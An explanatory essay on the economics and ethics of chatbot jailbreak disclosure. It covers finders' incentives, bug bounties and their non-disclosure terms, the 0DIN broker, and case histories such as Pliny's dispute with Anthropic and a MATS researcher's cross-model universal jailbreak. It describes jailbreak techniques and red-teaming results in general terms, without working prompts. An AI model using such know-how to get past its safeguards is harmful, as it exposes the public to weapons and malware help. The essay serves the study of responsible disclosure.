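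Other finders also affect this calculation. Suppose that at the end of each week there is a 10 per cent chance that someone else will publish the 20-week exploit, after which it lasts two more weeks. Its expected life if kept private falls to about 10.5 weeks, and the loss from publishing falls from 180 to about 85. That is less than the reward of 100, so the finder publishes. Waiting also puts the reward at risk, because most of it goes to whoever posts first. Several people who would each prefer to keep the exploit private may therefore race to publish it because none trusts the others to stay quiet.

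Finders are most likely to race to publish exploits that many people can find. When an exploit takes unusual skill to find, there are few rivals, so it lasts longer and its finder has less reason to hurry. Difficult exploits are therefore more likely than easy ones to stay private.

Even if nobody else finds an exploit, it may stop working when a new model is released. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in its tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A finder who expects a replacement model next month would gain only a few weeks of use by keeping an exploit private.

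A finder can also use an exploit privately first and publish it later. Someone who knew that an exploit would work for 20 weeks could use it for 18 and then publish, giving up at most two weeks of use and still collecting whatever reward was left. The developer would learn of the flaw shortly before the exploit stopped working anyway. To do this, the finder needs a good idea of when the exploit will stop working and an audience that will still care by then. Finders of chatbot exploits seldom have either, but an earlier generation of jailbreakers often had both.

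### How iPhone jailbreakers saved their exploits

Before chatbots, "jailbreaking" usually meant getting past Apple's restrictions on the iPhone to install unapproved apps. These jailbreaks relied on flaws in iOS, the phone's operating system, which Apple could fix with an update. One jailbreak, JailbreakMe, by a programmer known as Comex, was publicly available in July 2011. iClarified's *Apple Will Release a Software Update to Kill JailbreakMe* (2011) quotes an Apple spokeswoman saying the company was already developing a fix.

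Teams learned to hold an exploit until the right time to release it. Gotta Be Mobile's *iOS 7.1.1 Jailbreak Release Could Severely Delay iOS 8 Jailbreak* compares a new exploit to a heap of gold and explains that groups such as the evad3rs timed their releases so that Apple could not respond until the next version of iOS. Using an exploit on a minor update meant it was no longer available for a major one, so when another team unexpectedly released a jailbreak for iOS 7.1.1, the article warned that people could wait much longer for one that worked on iOS 8.

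Latin Post's *Jailbreak iOS 8* (2015) describes the same calculation a year later. Apple had closed the flaws behind an earlier iOS 8 jailbreak, and developers were reluctant to release a new one for version 8.3 because version 8.4 might close the flaws it used within a couple of months. They turned to 8.4 instead, because the next major release was not due until the autumn. A public exploit could last longer if they published it just after an update rather than just before one, so they had less to lose by publishing and did not need to keep it secret permanently.

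Finders may keep an exploit private because it helps them find others. iClarified's *Chpwn's Jailbreak to be Reserved as 'Failbreak' for iOS Jailbreak Developers Only* describes an iOS 6 jailbreak that its makers shared only with other jailbreak developers. The site understood that it would help these developers find jailbreaks for later versions of iOS 6 to release publicly. The jailbreak's makers therefore had a reason to protect it as a research tool, even though they meant to give the results away. A chatbot exploit may be similarly useful if getting past one safeguard lets the finder study the next.

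Withholding exploits frustrated some people who were waiting for jailbreaks. In comments on iClarified from July 2014, one reader asked why new jailbreaks still took so long if the purpose of saving exploits was to have them ready. Another resented developers who teased people with videos of their own jailbroken phones. Those videos were a form of partial disclosure, much like a screenshot of a chatbot's forbidden answer. They brought the developers attention but gave Apple little information about the flaws and gave other people no jailbreak to use.

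By 2019 most iPhone jailbreak code stayed private to keep Apple from patching it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Accidentally Unpatches Vulnerability, Leading to New iOS 12.4 Jailbreak* (2019). An exception came that August, after Apple mistakenly reopened a flaw in iOS 12.4 that it had already fixed. Someone noticed that an old jailbreak worked again, and a programmer called Pwn20wnd released a free jailbreak based on the flaw. Dark Reading's *Apple Misstep Leaves iPhones Open to Jailbreak* calls it what was believed to be the first public jailbreak of an up-to-date iPhone in several years. Publishing it probably gave up little, because Apple already had a working fix and the exploit would probably have stopped working soon anyway. Dark Reading adds that unpatched iPhone exploits can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so finders had a financial reason to keep the better ones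 private, as well as wanting to keep using them.

The comparison between iPhone and chatbot jailbreaks has limits. An iPhone owner can keep a jailbreak by declining an update, but a hosted model's provider updates it for everyone at once. Apple's major releases also followed a fairly predictable schedule, while an AI company can retrain a classifier at any time, so there is no safe period just after an update in which to publish.

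Saving an exploit for the next model is also risky, because the new model may refuse it for unrelated reasons, but publishing it may make it even less likely to work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes checking a new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. None of the previously reported cyberattack jailbreaks enabled Astra to produce a qualifying attack on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Once an exploit is on record, the developer can test every later model against it. A private exploit can still stop working if OpenAI tries a variation of it or an automated search finds it, but nobody is testing for that specific exploit.

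### Does a harder search make finders more secretive?

Finding a serious jailbreak in a well-guarded model has become much more work, as Davies's figures showed. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one as in the other. Davies attributes the gains to targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to the models' growing abilities, so a company that invests less should not expect the same gains.

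A 2026 test suggests that strong protection is no longer confined to biology. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked. Two results, six hours for cyberattacks on one model and several hours for biology on another, are too few to show a trend, but both times are much longer than the ten minutes that used to be enough.

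A finder deciding whether to publish an exploit should consider how much work it would take to replace, rather than how long it took to find, because staying quiet doesn't recover the hours already spent. If the finder could replace a patched exploit in an afternoon, they lose at most an afternoon's work by publishing it, however useful it was. The loss from publishing is therefore the smaller of *u*(*L* − *M*) and the work needed to find another exploit as good.

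In the earlier example, the exploit would last 20 weeks, and the finder has 180 to lose and a reward of 100 for publishing. If finding a replacement takes effort worth 15, the finder publishes, because a patch can set them back by at most 15. If the search becomes 40 times harder, a replacement takes effort worth 600. The finder then stands to lose the full 180 and keeps the exploit, even though the exploit and the reward are the same. Stronger safeguards can therefore lead a finder who would have published to keep an exploit private. They also reduce the number of rivals who might force the finder to publish.

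Better safeguards probably also increase the reward for publishing. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic claimed that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, according to HEAL Security. A claim like that makes a break such as Pliny's more impressive, regardless of how serious it was. But a finder can get much of that credit by announcing the break and showing a few examples. Better safeguards may therefore lead finders to post more screenshots and fewer working prompts, rather than stay silent.

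They also change who the finders are. For Astra, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming firms and gave them a testing interface that showed which safeguard layer had blocked a request. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that gave help with developing attacks, which OpenAI says it has addressed. One part of that work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and the searchers could read the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 such hours looking for universal jailbreaks. Hobbyists have none of these advantages. If employees and contractors increasingly find the hardest exploits, what they publish will depend more on their contracts than on their own judgement of the benefits and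 risks.

Automation could make finding exploits easy again. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Someone with a tool like that could run it again whenever an exploit was patched, so they would have little reason to protect any single prompt and more reason to hide the tool.

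None of this is direct evidence that finders have become more secretive. The institute's figures measure how long its own experts take to find exploits, and those experts report what they find to developers however long it took. Answering the question would require comparing what independent finders did with easy and hard exploits, but public collections don't include the hard ones that finders kept private. The figures on effort may also become less complete. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not get its usual early access to Anthropic's newest model in September 2026.

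### Fear of causing harm

Some finders keep an exploit private because they fear what others would do with it. This motive is different from wanting to keep using the exploit. A finder with no use for instructions on making a poison may still refuse to publish a prompt that produces them.

Davies's team gave a demonstration of this kind to the New York Times, whose report ran in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team sent an AI system thousands of automated questions until it produced a list of materials and a recipe for making a lethal mixture at home. The newspaper agreed not to name the system, for safety reasons. Davies told the newspaper that there are some questions "you definitely don't want the model to give the answer to". A government team does not want to use the recipe and has no followers to impress with it, so concern about harm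 is the most natural explanation for the secrecy. The case is weaker evidence about independent finders, whose motives are more mixed.

Slow patching encourages publication by finders who mainly want to keep using an exploit, but discourages it by finders who worry about harm. Suppose a finder has no personal use for an exploit, gets the same reward of 100 for publishing it, and counts each week of public misuse as a harm of 30. If the developer patches in two weeks, the harm comes to 60 and publishing is acceptable. If the patch takes ten weeks, the harm comes to 300 and the finder keeps quiet.

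Finders' view of the likely harm also depends on the topic. Few people would hesitate to post a prompt for rude song lyrics, but more would hesitate to post one that helps with biological misuse. Biological exploits are also among those that take experts longest to find, so finders have two motives to keep them secret: preventing harm and continuing to use the exploit. An outsider may be unable to tell which motive applies, because someone who calls a prompt too dangerous to release may still be using it.

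Some people who take the danger seriously publish anyway. Shen and colleagues acknowledged that their work could help people misuse the models, but they released their collection of 1,405 jailbreaks because they thought raising awareness was more important. They had first reported their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and one of the prompt websites. Only one of the five had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper. Most of the prompts were already public, so releasing the collection added less danger than publishing a new exploit would have.

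Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned that criminals could use the flaw behind Comex's JailbreakMe to infect phones without their owners' knowledge. According to iClarified, Comex also released a patch that people could install after jailbreaking, so his users had protection while Apple was still working on its own fix. The finder of a chatbot exploit can't release a patch like this, because only the provider can change a hosted model.

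Companies withhold information for similar reasons. OpenAI published a summary of its report on Astra's safeguards but left out details that might help attackers. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of this was caution, because companies also have commercial reasons not to describe their weaknesses.

A finder who worries about harm prevents little of it by telling nobody, because the flaw remains and the next person to find it may have fewer scruples. Unlike someone who wants to keep using the exploit, the worried finder loses nothing if the developer patches it, and so has good reason to report it privately if someone at the company will listen.

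## What does a finder gain by reporting an exploit to the developer?

A finder who reports an exploit gives up the attention that a public post would bring and can no longer use the exploit once the developer patches it. In return, the finder may get money, access to an unreleased model, or only the knowledge that the developer has fixed the flaw.

Payment for reporting jailbreaks is fairly new. In August 2024, Anthropic was expanding a small, invitation-only bounty to offer up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Participants would attack safeguards that the public had not yet seen. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process at the time for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, which was slightly unfair to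 Anthropic given its existing bounty.

### Two months, ten questions and no winner

Those safeguards were Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. To build them, Anthropic writes a list of rules, called a constitution, about what people may and may not ask about. A language model generates thousands of examples of what is allowed and what isn't, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. The classifier for answers can stop an answer while the model is still writing it.

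Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first large test in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to find a way of prompting the model that would make it answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pay depended on how many of the questions a participant's method got the model to answer, up to $15,000. Anthropic counted 183 people as active over the two months.

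The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attempt (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. Nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The best attempt got six questions answered with roughly as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

One report looked like a winner at first. Anthropic's staff traced its success to a mistake in how they had connected the classifier to the model, which let up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer. The company might have missed this mistake if it had tested the classifier only on its own.

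The result somewhat overstates how well the safeguards worked in practice, because this prototype also refused a great many harmless requests. The researchers then built a more usable version, which raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. It blocked over 95 per cent of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone, but those attempts were automated, so they did not test it against people trying to win $15,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also by Anthropic staff, reports that human attackers spent more than 1,700 hours red teaming a later design, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions as full as an undefended model's.

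These tests suggest that a bounty hunter can expect a long search that will probably not win the full prize. They are not independent evidence of how safe Anthropic's models are, because Anthropic chose the questions and graded the answers.

### What the bounties pay for now

The prizes have risen since then. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that programme closed in May, participants moved to another one on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or forums, if the jailbreaks unlocked information about biological threats.

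Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) raises the maximum reward to $35,000. The programme is now permanent, but people must apply. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of Anthropic's most advanced model, with the same classifiers that ordinary users face. Anthropic pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers they get from the model are, and it alone decides whether those answers reveal enough to earn a reward.

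OpenAI has made its rewards for finding jailbreaks more generous. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions in a fresh chat without setting off its moderation system. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize at $25,000 but required answers to only five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top prize to $50,000. It may also give smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion.

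OpenAI offered twice the money for half the questions, which suggests that it was getting fewer universal jailbreaks than it wanted. Perhaps they had become too hard to find, or too few capable people were looking.

Even a $50,000 bounty can be poor pay for the time spent looking for an exploit. Suppose a finder expects to spend 100 hours and thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of winning. Her expected reward is $2,500, or $25 an hour. A security professional could earn more from contract work, with no risk of going unpaid. The bounty makes more sense for someone who would enjoy the search anyway, or who has already found the exploit and is deciding what to do with it.

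Some jailbreakers may have trouble getting into a developer's red-teaming programme. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and invites biology red teamers it has already vetted. Anthropic has asked for experienced red teamers or people with a record of finding jailbreaks. Companies have good reasons to vet people before giving them questions about biological weapons, but many of the best-known jailbreakers are pseudonymous hobbyists. When Pliny and John V appeared on the Latent Space podcast, it disguised their voices.

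### Silence as a condition of payment

OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their biology bounties to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Anthropic's allows participants to say that the programme exists and that the company selected them, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

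Coordinated disclosure normally lets the finder eventually publish and take credit. Anthropic roughly follows this practice for ordinary software flaws. In its public security bounty terms, it supports researchers' right to disclose what they discover but asks them to wait for written confirmation first, whereas the wait for jailbreaks has no end date.

The difference has a plausible justification. A patched jailbreak, unlike a patched software flaw, may work again once reworded, and a published description would show people what to reword. The company can also fairly say that joining is voluntary.

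But a finder who must stay silent permanently gets no public credit for the exploit, which is the reward many publishers care about most. A student in Alex Albert's position could list his selection for the programme on a CV but could not show an employer, or his followers, what he had found. Suppose the credit for publishing an exploit is worth $10,000 to its finder. A $35,000 bounty then leaves her only $25,000 better off than publishing would. For a famous jailbreaker who gets contracts through his reputation, the credit might be worth more than the whole bounty.

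Anthropic promises security researchers that it will never try to stop them reporting a similar software flaw to another organisation, but its jailbreak programme makes no such promise. The programme bans finders from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities" outside it, which appears to cover a report to OpenAI or Google. On a plain reading of the programme's terms, a finder whose prompt works on several companies' models would need Anthropic's consent before warning the others.

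### Nothing for the narrow jailbreak

The novelist from the first section, whose framing gets a model to write password-stealing software, would struggle to get paid. Her exploit works for only one task, which is unrelated to biology, so it doesn't meet the terms of either private bounty.

OpenAI also has a public programme, introduced in March 2026, for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). One example is text on a web page that hijacks someone's AI agent and makes it leak their data. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. The novelist would have to persuade the company that hers meets both conditions.

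Similarly, Google excludes jailbreaks from its dedicated bounty for AI flaws, which pays up to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still wants people to report jailbreaks, but does not think a reward programme is the right way to deal with them.

If the novelist's exploit worked on Fable 5, she could send it to the HackerOne programme that Anthropic opened for that model in the summer of 2026. The programme reviews potential cybersecurity jailbreaks. When Anthropic announced it, the company did not limit it to universal jailbreaks or mention any payment. Anthropic does not accept tricks that get the model to reveal its standing instructions, because the company publishes those itself.

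It is reasonable for developers to pay only for universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues argue that a beginner trying to make a weapon would need correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions, and could not tell a good answer from a bad one. A jailbreak that works for only one of those questions would help this person little. Narrow jailbreaks are also much more common. If Anthropic paid $500 for each one, people could keep generating variations, and its staff would spend their time deciding which were new. OpenAI gives the example of jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine.

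The argument works less well for cyberattacks, where one working program may be all the attacker needs. It also leaves out that people often build universal jailbreaks by combining partial methods, each of which looks unimportant when a developer assesses it alone. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by letting assessors raise the rating of a jailbreak that becomes more severe when combined with others.

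A large prize for a complete solution can lead finders to hold back partial ones. Suppose someone has a method that gets the model to answer four of OpenAI's five questions, and she expects a discretionary award of $5,000 for it. If she reports it now, OpenAI may patch it and end her search. If she waits and gets the fifth answer, she wins $50,000. Waiting has the higher expected value if she thinks her chance of finishing is above 10 per cent, even if failure would leave her with nothing. While she waits, OpenAI does not know about a method that gets past its safeguards on four of the five questions.

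Competition reduces this effect, much as it pushes people to publish sooner. OpenAI's earlier prizes went to the first person to succeed, and Anthropic's security bounty pays only the first person to report a given flaw.

### Pliny's argument with Anthropic

Developers also learn how skilled attackers think from the failed attempts of people who never win, and can use those attempts to train the next classifier. This led to a public dispute in February 2025.

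Anthropic opened its classifiers to everyone in a challenge with eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. Pliny said on Latent Space that people on Twitter urged him to try, so he adapted one of his old prompts and got about halfway. Then, by his account, the page stopped showing him new questions. He resubmitted the answer he already had, the automated judge kept accepting it, and he reached the closing message. He posted a video and explained what had happened.

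Anthropic replied that it had fixed a bug in the interface and that its records showed no winner, and it invited people to try again. Pliny was back at the first level and, by his account, not keen to find another universal jailbreak for nothing. He asked what he would get out of it, and whether Anthropic would release the data it was "farming from the community for free". The company then added a bounty, which he remembered as $20,000 or $30,000. He refused to take part unless Anthropic made the data public, which it did not do.

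Anthropic announced that it would pay a total of $55,000 to the four people who passed all eight levels of its jailbreaking challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In an earlier post on X, dated 9 February and reproduced by The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike, who helps lead the company's safety research, wrote that someone had passed every level but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Participants had by then sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge.

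The two sides also disagreed about what counts as one jailbreak. Leike wanted a single method that worked on all eight levels. One of the podcast's hosts thought this looked like moving the goalposts, and Pliny asked how anyone could define a single jailbreak when the wording changes with every question and the attack takes several messages. But the requirement was not new. The paper on the first test, released with the challenge, defines a universal jailbreak as an approach that works on the vast majority of questions in a subject, which can be an automated procedure as well as a fixed text. Pliny is right that borderline cases are still open to argument. He also complained that the automated judge accepted bad answers and rejected good ones, which would matter a good deal to anyone competing for money.

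His complaint about the data is stronger. Volunteers did thousands of hours of work, and one company got the results. Other developers could have used those 300,000 messages to improve their own defences. A full release would also have given attackers many attempts that almost worked, which they could build on. But Anthropic could have released only part of the data or waited before releasing it, and Pliny has said he would accept a delay.

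Anthropic's current bounty terms let the company use, store, share or publish whatever participants submit, for as long as it likes and with no further obligation to them.

HackAPrompt, which met Pliny's demand for open data, shows that finders can get better terms. Its organisers released the attacks, so all developers could study them, including small ones that could never afford a bounty programme. But everyone else could download the file at the same time, so an open contest suits old or weak exploits better than exploits that get a model to help with a biological weapon.

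### What happens after the report

Some finders report exploits with no prospect of payment. In August 2025 a researcher at MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, was building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly misbehave. To train them, the researcher wrote a tool that got language models to invent realistic records of agents doing harmful things.

On 9 September the researcher began to wonder whether a criminal could use the same instructions for something else. After two or three hours of changes, they worked reliably as a universal jailbreak on one model. Within about three days the researcher had confirmed that they worked on three of the four leading models of the time, without being adjusted for each one. Other people had already documented every technique involved, but apparently the developers had not defended their models against this combination.

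The researcher started reporting the jailbreak to developers that month, though some had no way to receive a report. The researcher later published test results and a very general description, but not the prompt itself. A fuller private report is available on request to AI companies and government safety institutes.

This case is close to the best a developer can hope for from an outsider. The finder had no followers to impress and no use for the model's answers. The jailbreak was a by-product of other work, so the finder lost little by giving it up, but also gained little visible reward and had to decide almost alone how much was safe to say. Even naming the most vulnerable models was a difficult choice, because it puts pressure on their developers but shows attackers which models to target.

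The effect of the reports is unclear. The researcher eventually tested 23 models from seven providers on 179 forbidden requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, complied with all of them under the jailbreak, while several newer Anthropic models complied with none. Grok had been among the easiest models to break in autumn 2025 but had become much more resistant. One of Google's models still answered most of the requests about cyberattacks. The improvements may have come from the reports, or from better safeguards that would have stopped the jailbreak anyway. The researcher thought Grok's developer might have fixed this specific flaw, but the researcher had no confirmation.

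Meanwhile, Pliny independently came up with a jailbreak based on a similar idea and posted it. The researcher's version was slightly older, but Pliny's was the one people saw. The researcher's silence did not keep the general approach secret, but it did give the developers that received the report a chance to prepare.

Other finders have lost patience with the developer and published. AIM-Nelson (2026), in *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, claims to have reported a universal jailbreak to Anthropic on 17 February 2026 and to have published after 94 days without a substantive answer. According to this account, the finder tried six channels at Anthropic and eight US government bodies, and the only replies from a person at Anthropic were two template messages sent sixteen minutes apart. One thanked the finder for "feedback and thoughtful suggestions" and the other passed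 the matter to a security team. In April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, and the finder says the jailbreak still worked on it.

This account comes from the finder, who published a technical paper and a record of the correspondence but offers to verify the findings only for Anthropic and official bodies. Other readers therefore cannot easily check whether the jailbreak is as serious as the paper claims. Anthropic may have looked at the report and decided that the jailbreak was less serious than claimed.

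HackerOne dismissed both of the finder's reports, which would be expected if they went to Anthropic's public security bounty, because it excludes jailbreaks. The bounty's page tells people to email jailbreaks to a dedicated address, but AIM-Nelson says no one at that address ever replied. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives a different address for the same purpose, so a finder could reasonably be unsure which one is monitored.

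If the account is accurate, Anthropic lost the finder's goodwill, and other people who read the story may decide to publish without waiting 94 days. A finder who reports an exploit and hears nothing gets no payment or credit and cannot tell whether the danger has passed. Publishing is then the only way left to get a response. At the end of June, about five weeks after the finder's deadline, Anthropic announced that it was setting up a team to watch its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. It did not connect the team with AIM-Nelson's complaint, and the dispute over Fable 5 was reason enough to set one up.

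### One report for several developers

The MATS researcher's jailbreak affected models from several companies, and each company had to learn about it separately. Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want finders to use a standard report form, so a company can quickly reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is. They also want developers to accept reports of many kinds of flaw and to give legal protection to people who test in good faith. They call for shared infrastructure that would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, including other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

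A shared reporting system would make reporting much less work for finders. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models and each report takes three hours to write, send and follow up, reporting to all five takes 15 hours. An unpaid finder may well stop after the first one or two. With a shared system, reporting to all five would take three hours. Posting the prompt on X takes five minutes and reaches all five companies, but it also makes the jailbreak public.

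Developers have since adopted parts of this. OpenAI's public programme covers a wider range of safety problems than a conventional security bounty but excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale could give companies a shared way to describe the reports they receive. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government when someone finds a significant jailbreak, and to share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It has made no similar promise to tell competing developers, whose models may fail in the same way.

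## Who else pays for an exploit?

A jailbreaker who earns nothing from the developer may still find a buyer elsewhere. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI, and companies often excluded jailbreaks from the flaws they wanted reported.

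Brokers buy exploits from finders and sell the details to subscribers. Security firms pay their own staff to look for exploits and use the results as advertising. Criminals pay for what a jailbroken model can do for them. Depending on who paid, the model's developer may get a full report, learn of the exploit only from the news, or never hear about it.

### Selling to a broker

Brokers were buying ordinary software flaws long before chatbots. Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* traces the practice to 2002, when iDefense began paying for security flaws in any vendor's products. The Zero Day Initiative followed in 2005. In 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, set up 0DIN (0Day Investigative Network), a similar broker for flaws in AI models.

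0DIN pays between $500 and $15,000 for a flaw, with the largest sums for work such as extracting a model's inner workings. In June 2026, according to 0DIN's *Program Scope*, getting past a model's safeguards earned $500 to $1,000. The jailbreak did not have to be universal, so the novelist whose framing produces password-stealing software might be paid. 0DIN did not pay for a drug recipe from Claude or a copyrighted text from Grok.

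A prompt is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge it without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. 0DIN partly solves this by inviting finders to send only a summary and the names of the affected models at first. Within three business days, 0DIN tells them whether the flaw qualifies and roughly what it might pay, and they decide whether to send the rest. Those who do still have to trust 0DIN, since it decides the final amount.

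For a low-severity flaw, 0DIN pays the second finder half as much as the first and the third a fifth as much, so three people might get $500, $250 and $100 for the same discovery. This makes being second less painful than it is on X. But 0DIN accepts only flaws that haven't been reported or published elsewhere, so a finder who warns the developer first gives up the sale.

Marco Figueroa, who runs 0DIN, told Pivot Point Security (2026) that he had expected to need skilled hackers and people with doctorates, but the first submissions came from musicians, teachers and artists. The leaderboard in 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* credits one person with 157 submissions. At $500 each, a hundred accepted reports would earn $50,000, the top prize OpenAI has offered for a single universal jailbreak since July 2026. Being paid per report suits people who can find many small exploits but would probably never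 complete a large one.

Sellers can stay anonymous in public, but they must show 0DIN a passport or similar identification before it pays them. They also must not have exploited the flaw for their own gain, so someone who has been making money from a jailbreak can't honestly sell it to 0DIN once it starts to fail.

### When the developer hears from 0DIN

Once 0DIN has agreed a contract with the finder, it tries to reach the developer through a published security contact or, if there is none, a general security or support address. It offers an overview of the flaw, and the developer can then ask for the full report. The finder therefore doesn't have to chase several companies. This process resembles the shared reporting system that Longpre and colleagues proposed, except that 0DIN also sells the contents of the reports.

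The arrangement can work well. In February 2025, 0DIN described a flaw its researchers had found in Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and said Amazon had fixed it quickly. But a developer that doesn't answer, or doesn't ask for the full report, learns at most that some kind of jailbreak exists.

0DIN gives paying subscribers sample prompts, the models' answers, test results and rules for detecting similar attacks. Its free plan leaves out the prompts and answers. The customers are mainly companies that build products on somebody else's model. They can't retrain that model, but they can check whether a known jailbreak works on their own chatbot and block it there. Figueroa told Pivot Point Security that his staff also adapt the jailbreaks they buy to 11 industries, including separate versions for hospitals and health insurers.

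Subscribers may get a working prompt before the developer does. Figueroa (2025), in *ODIN Product Launch*, said a jailbreak would reach the feed within hours of his researchers confirming it. The developer hears about it only after the contract, and gets only an outline unless it asks for more.

This also gives more people access to working attacks. The launch pitch in Product Hunt's *0DIN.ai Threat Intel* recommends the feed to attackers as well as defenders. By "attackers", 0DIN presumably means people whom companies hire to test their systems. A corporate customer has more to lose from a leak than a member of a Discord group, but each new subscriber still adds to the risk that the prompt could leak.

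### A year before publication

For a flaw in an application built on a model, 0DIN gives the developer up to 120 days before it publishes the flaw, if it can reach the developer. It sets no deadline for a flaw in the model itself, which it publishes once it decides, in its sole discretion, that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models.

One low-severity jailbreak shows how long that can take. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "LISP Documentation Transform" Tactic* says it was disclosed on 19 August 2025 and published on 11 August 2026, 357 days later. 0DIN doesn't define "disclosed" there, but it probably means the day 0DIN received the report or told the developer. The jailbreak affected three Claude models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1. By June 2026, none of the three was on 0DIN's list of models whose flaws it would buy.

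Even then, the public got a short description and 0DIN kept the full prompts for customers. Most of 0DIN's public records likewise contain only general information, such as the kind of flaw and who found it, while a small approved set includes the prompts, according to *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026).

The finder has to wait too. Under 0DIN's current terms, someone who accepts a contract must keep the details confidential until 0DIN publishes, and gets credit in the published notice. A finder who mostly wants money may not mind waiting a year, but one who wants to be known as the first to break a new model would get the credit after people had stopped using that model.

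0DIN may delay publication because it fears that people will reword a patched jailbreak, but it also makes money from the delay. It promised customers "hundreds of days of early access" on its *Public Disclosures* page, which listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones in late August 2026. 0DIN therefore has a commercial interest in waiting longer to decide that a flaw is safe to publish. Nothing shows that it has held back a report for this reason, and it says that developers use the same reports to patch their systems.

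The lack of a deadline also takes pressure off developers. In ordinary software, Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor 120 days. If the vendor has neither a fix nor a reasonable explanation by then, the broker publishes a limited warning so that users can protect themselves. A developer that ignores 0DIN's message about a model faces no such deadline, and 0DIN's rule keeps the jailbreak private as long as it works on mainstream models.

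Mozilla gives some of the material away. Its *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced a free tool for testing models, with 179 tests from the wider community and six from 0DIN's bounty programme. Six is few for a programme with hundreds of reports, but that is understandable if customers pay for the rest.

### Breaking a model on its first day

A security firm can profit from a jailbreak without selling it. If its staff break a famous new model, journalists write about the firm, and companies planning to use the model may hire the firm to protect them.

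SC Media reported that within a day of GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have got instructions for explosive devices out of it. Breaking the model so quickly looked more impressive because OpenAI had said that people spent about 5,000 hours attacking it before its release.

One of the groups was NeuralTrust, whose researchers had broken Grok-4 in two days, according to SecurityWeek. NeuralTrust publicly named and outlined its method, and said that GPT-5 had produced a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Dataconomy's *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* (2025) reports that NeuralTrust had contacted OpenAI but had not heard back. The firm's head of growth said it would be happy to share its findings, which suggests that it had kept some details private. The article appeared five days after GPT-5's release, so OpenAI had very little time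 to act before the publicity.

Tenable (2025), another security company, published its own claim on 11 August. It also said it had needed less than 24 hours, and it began the headline with its own name. SecurityWeek reports that a third firm, SPLX, told business customers that GPT-5 without extra protection was "nearly unusable for enterprise". A company that believed this would have a reason to buy extra protection.

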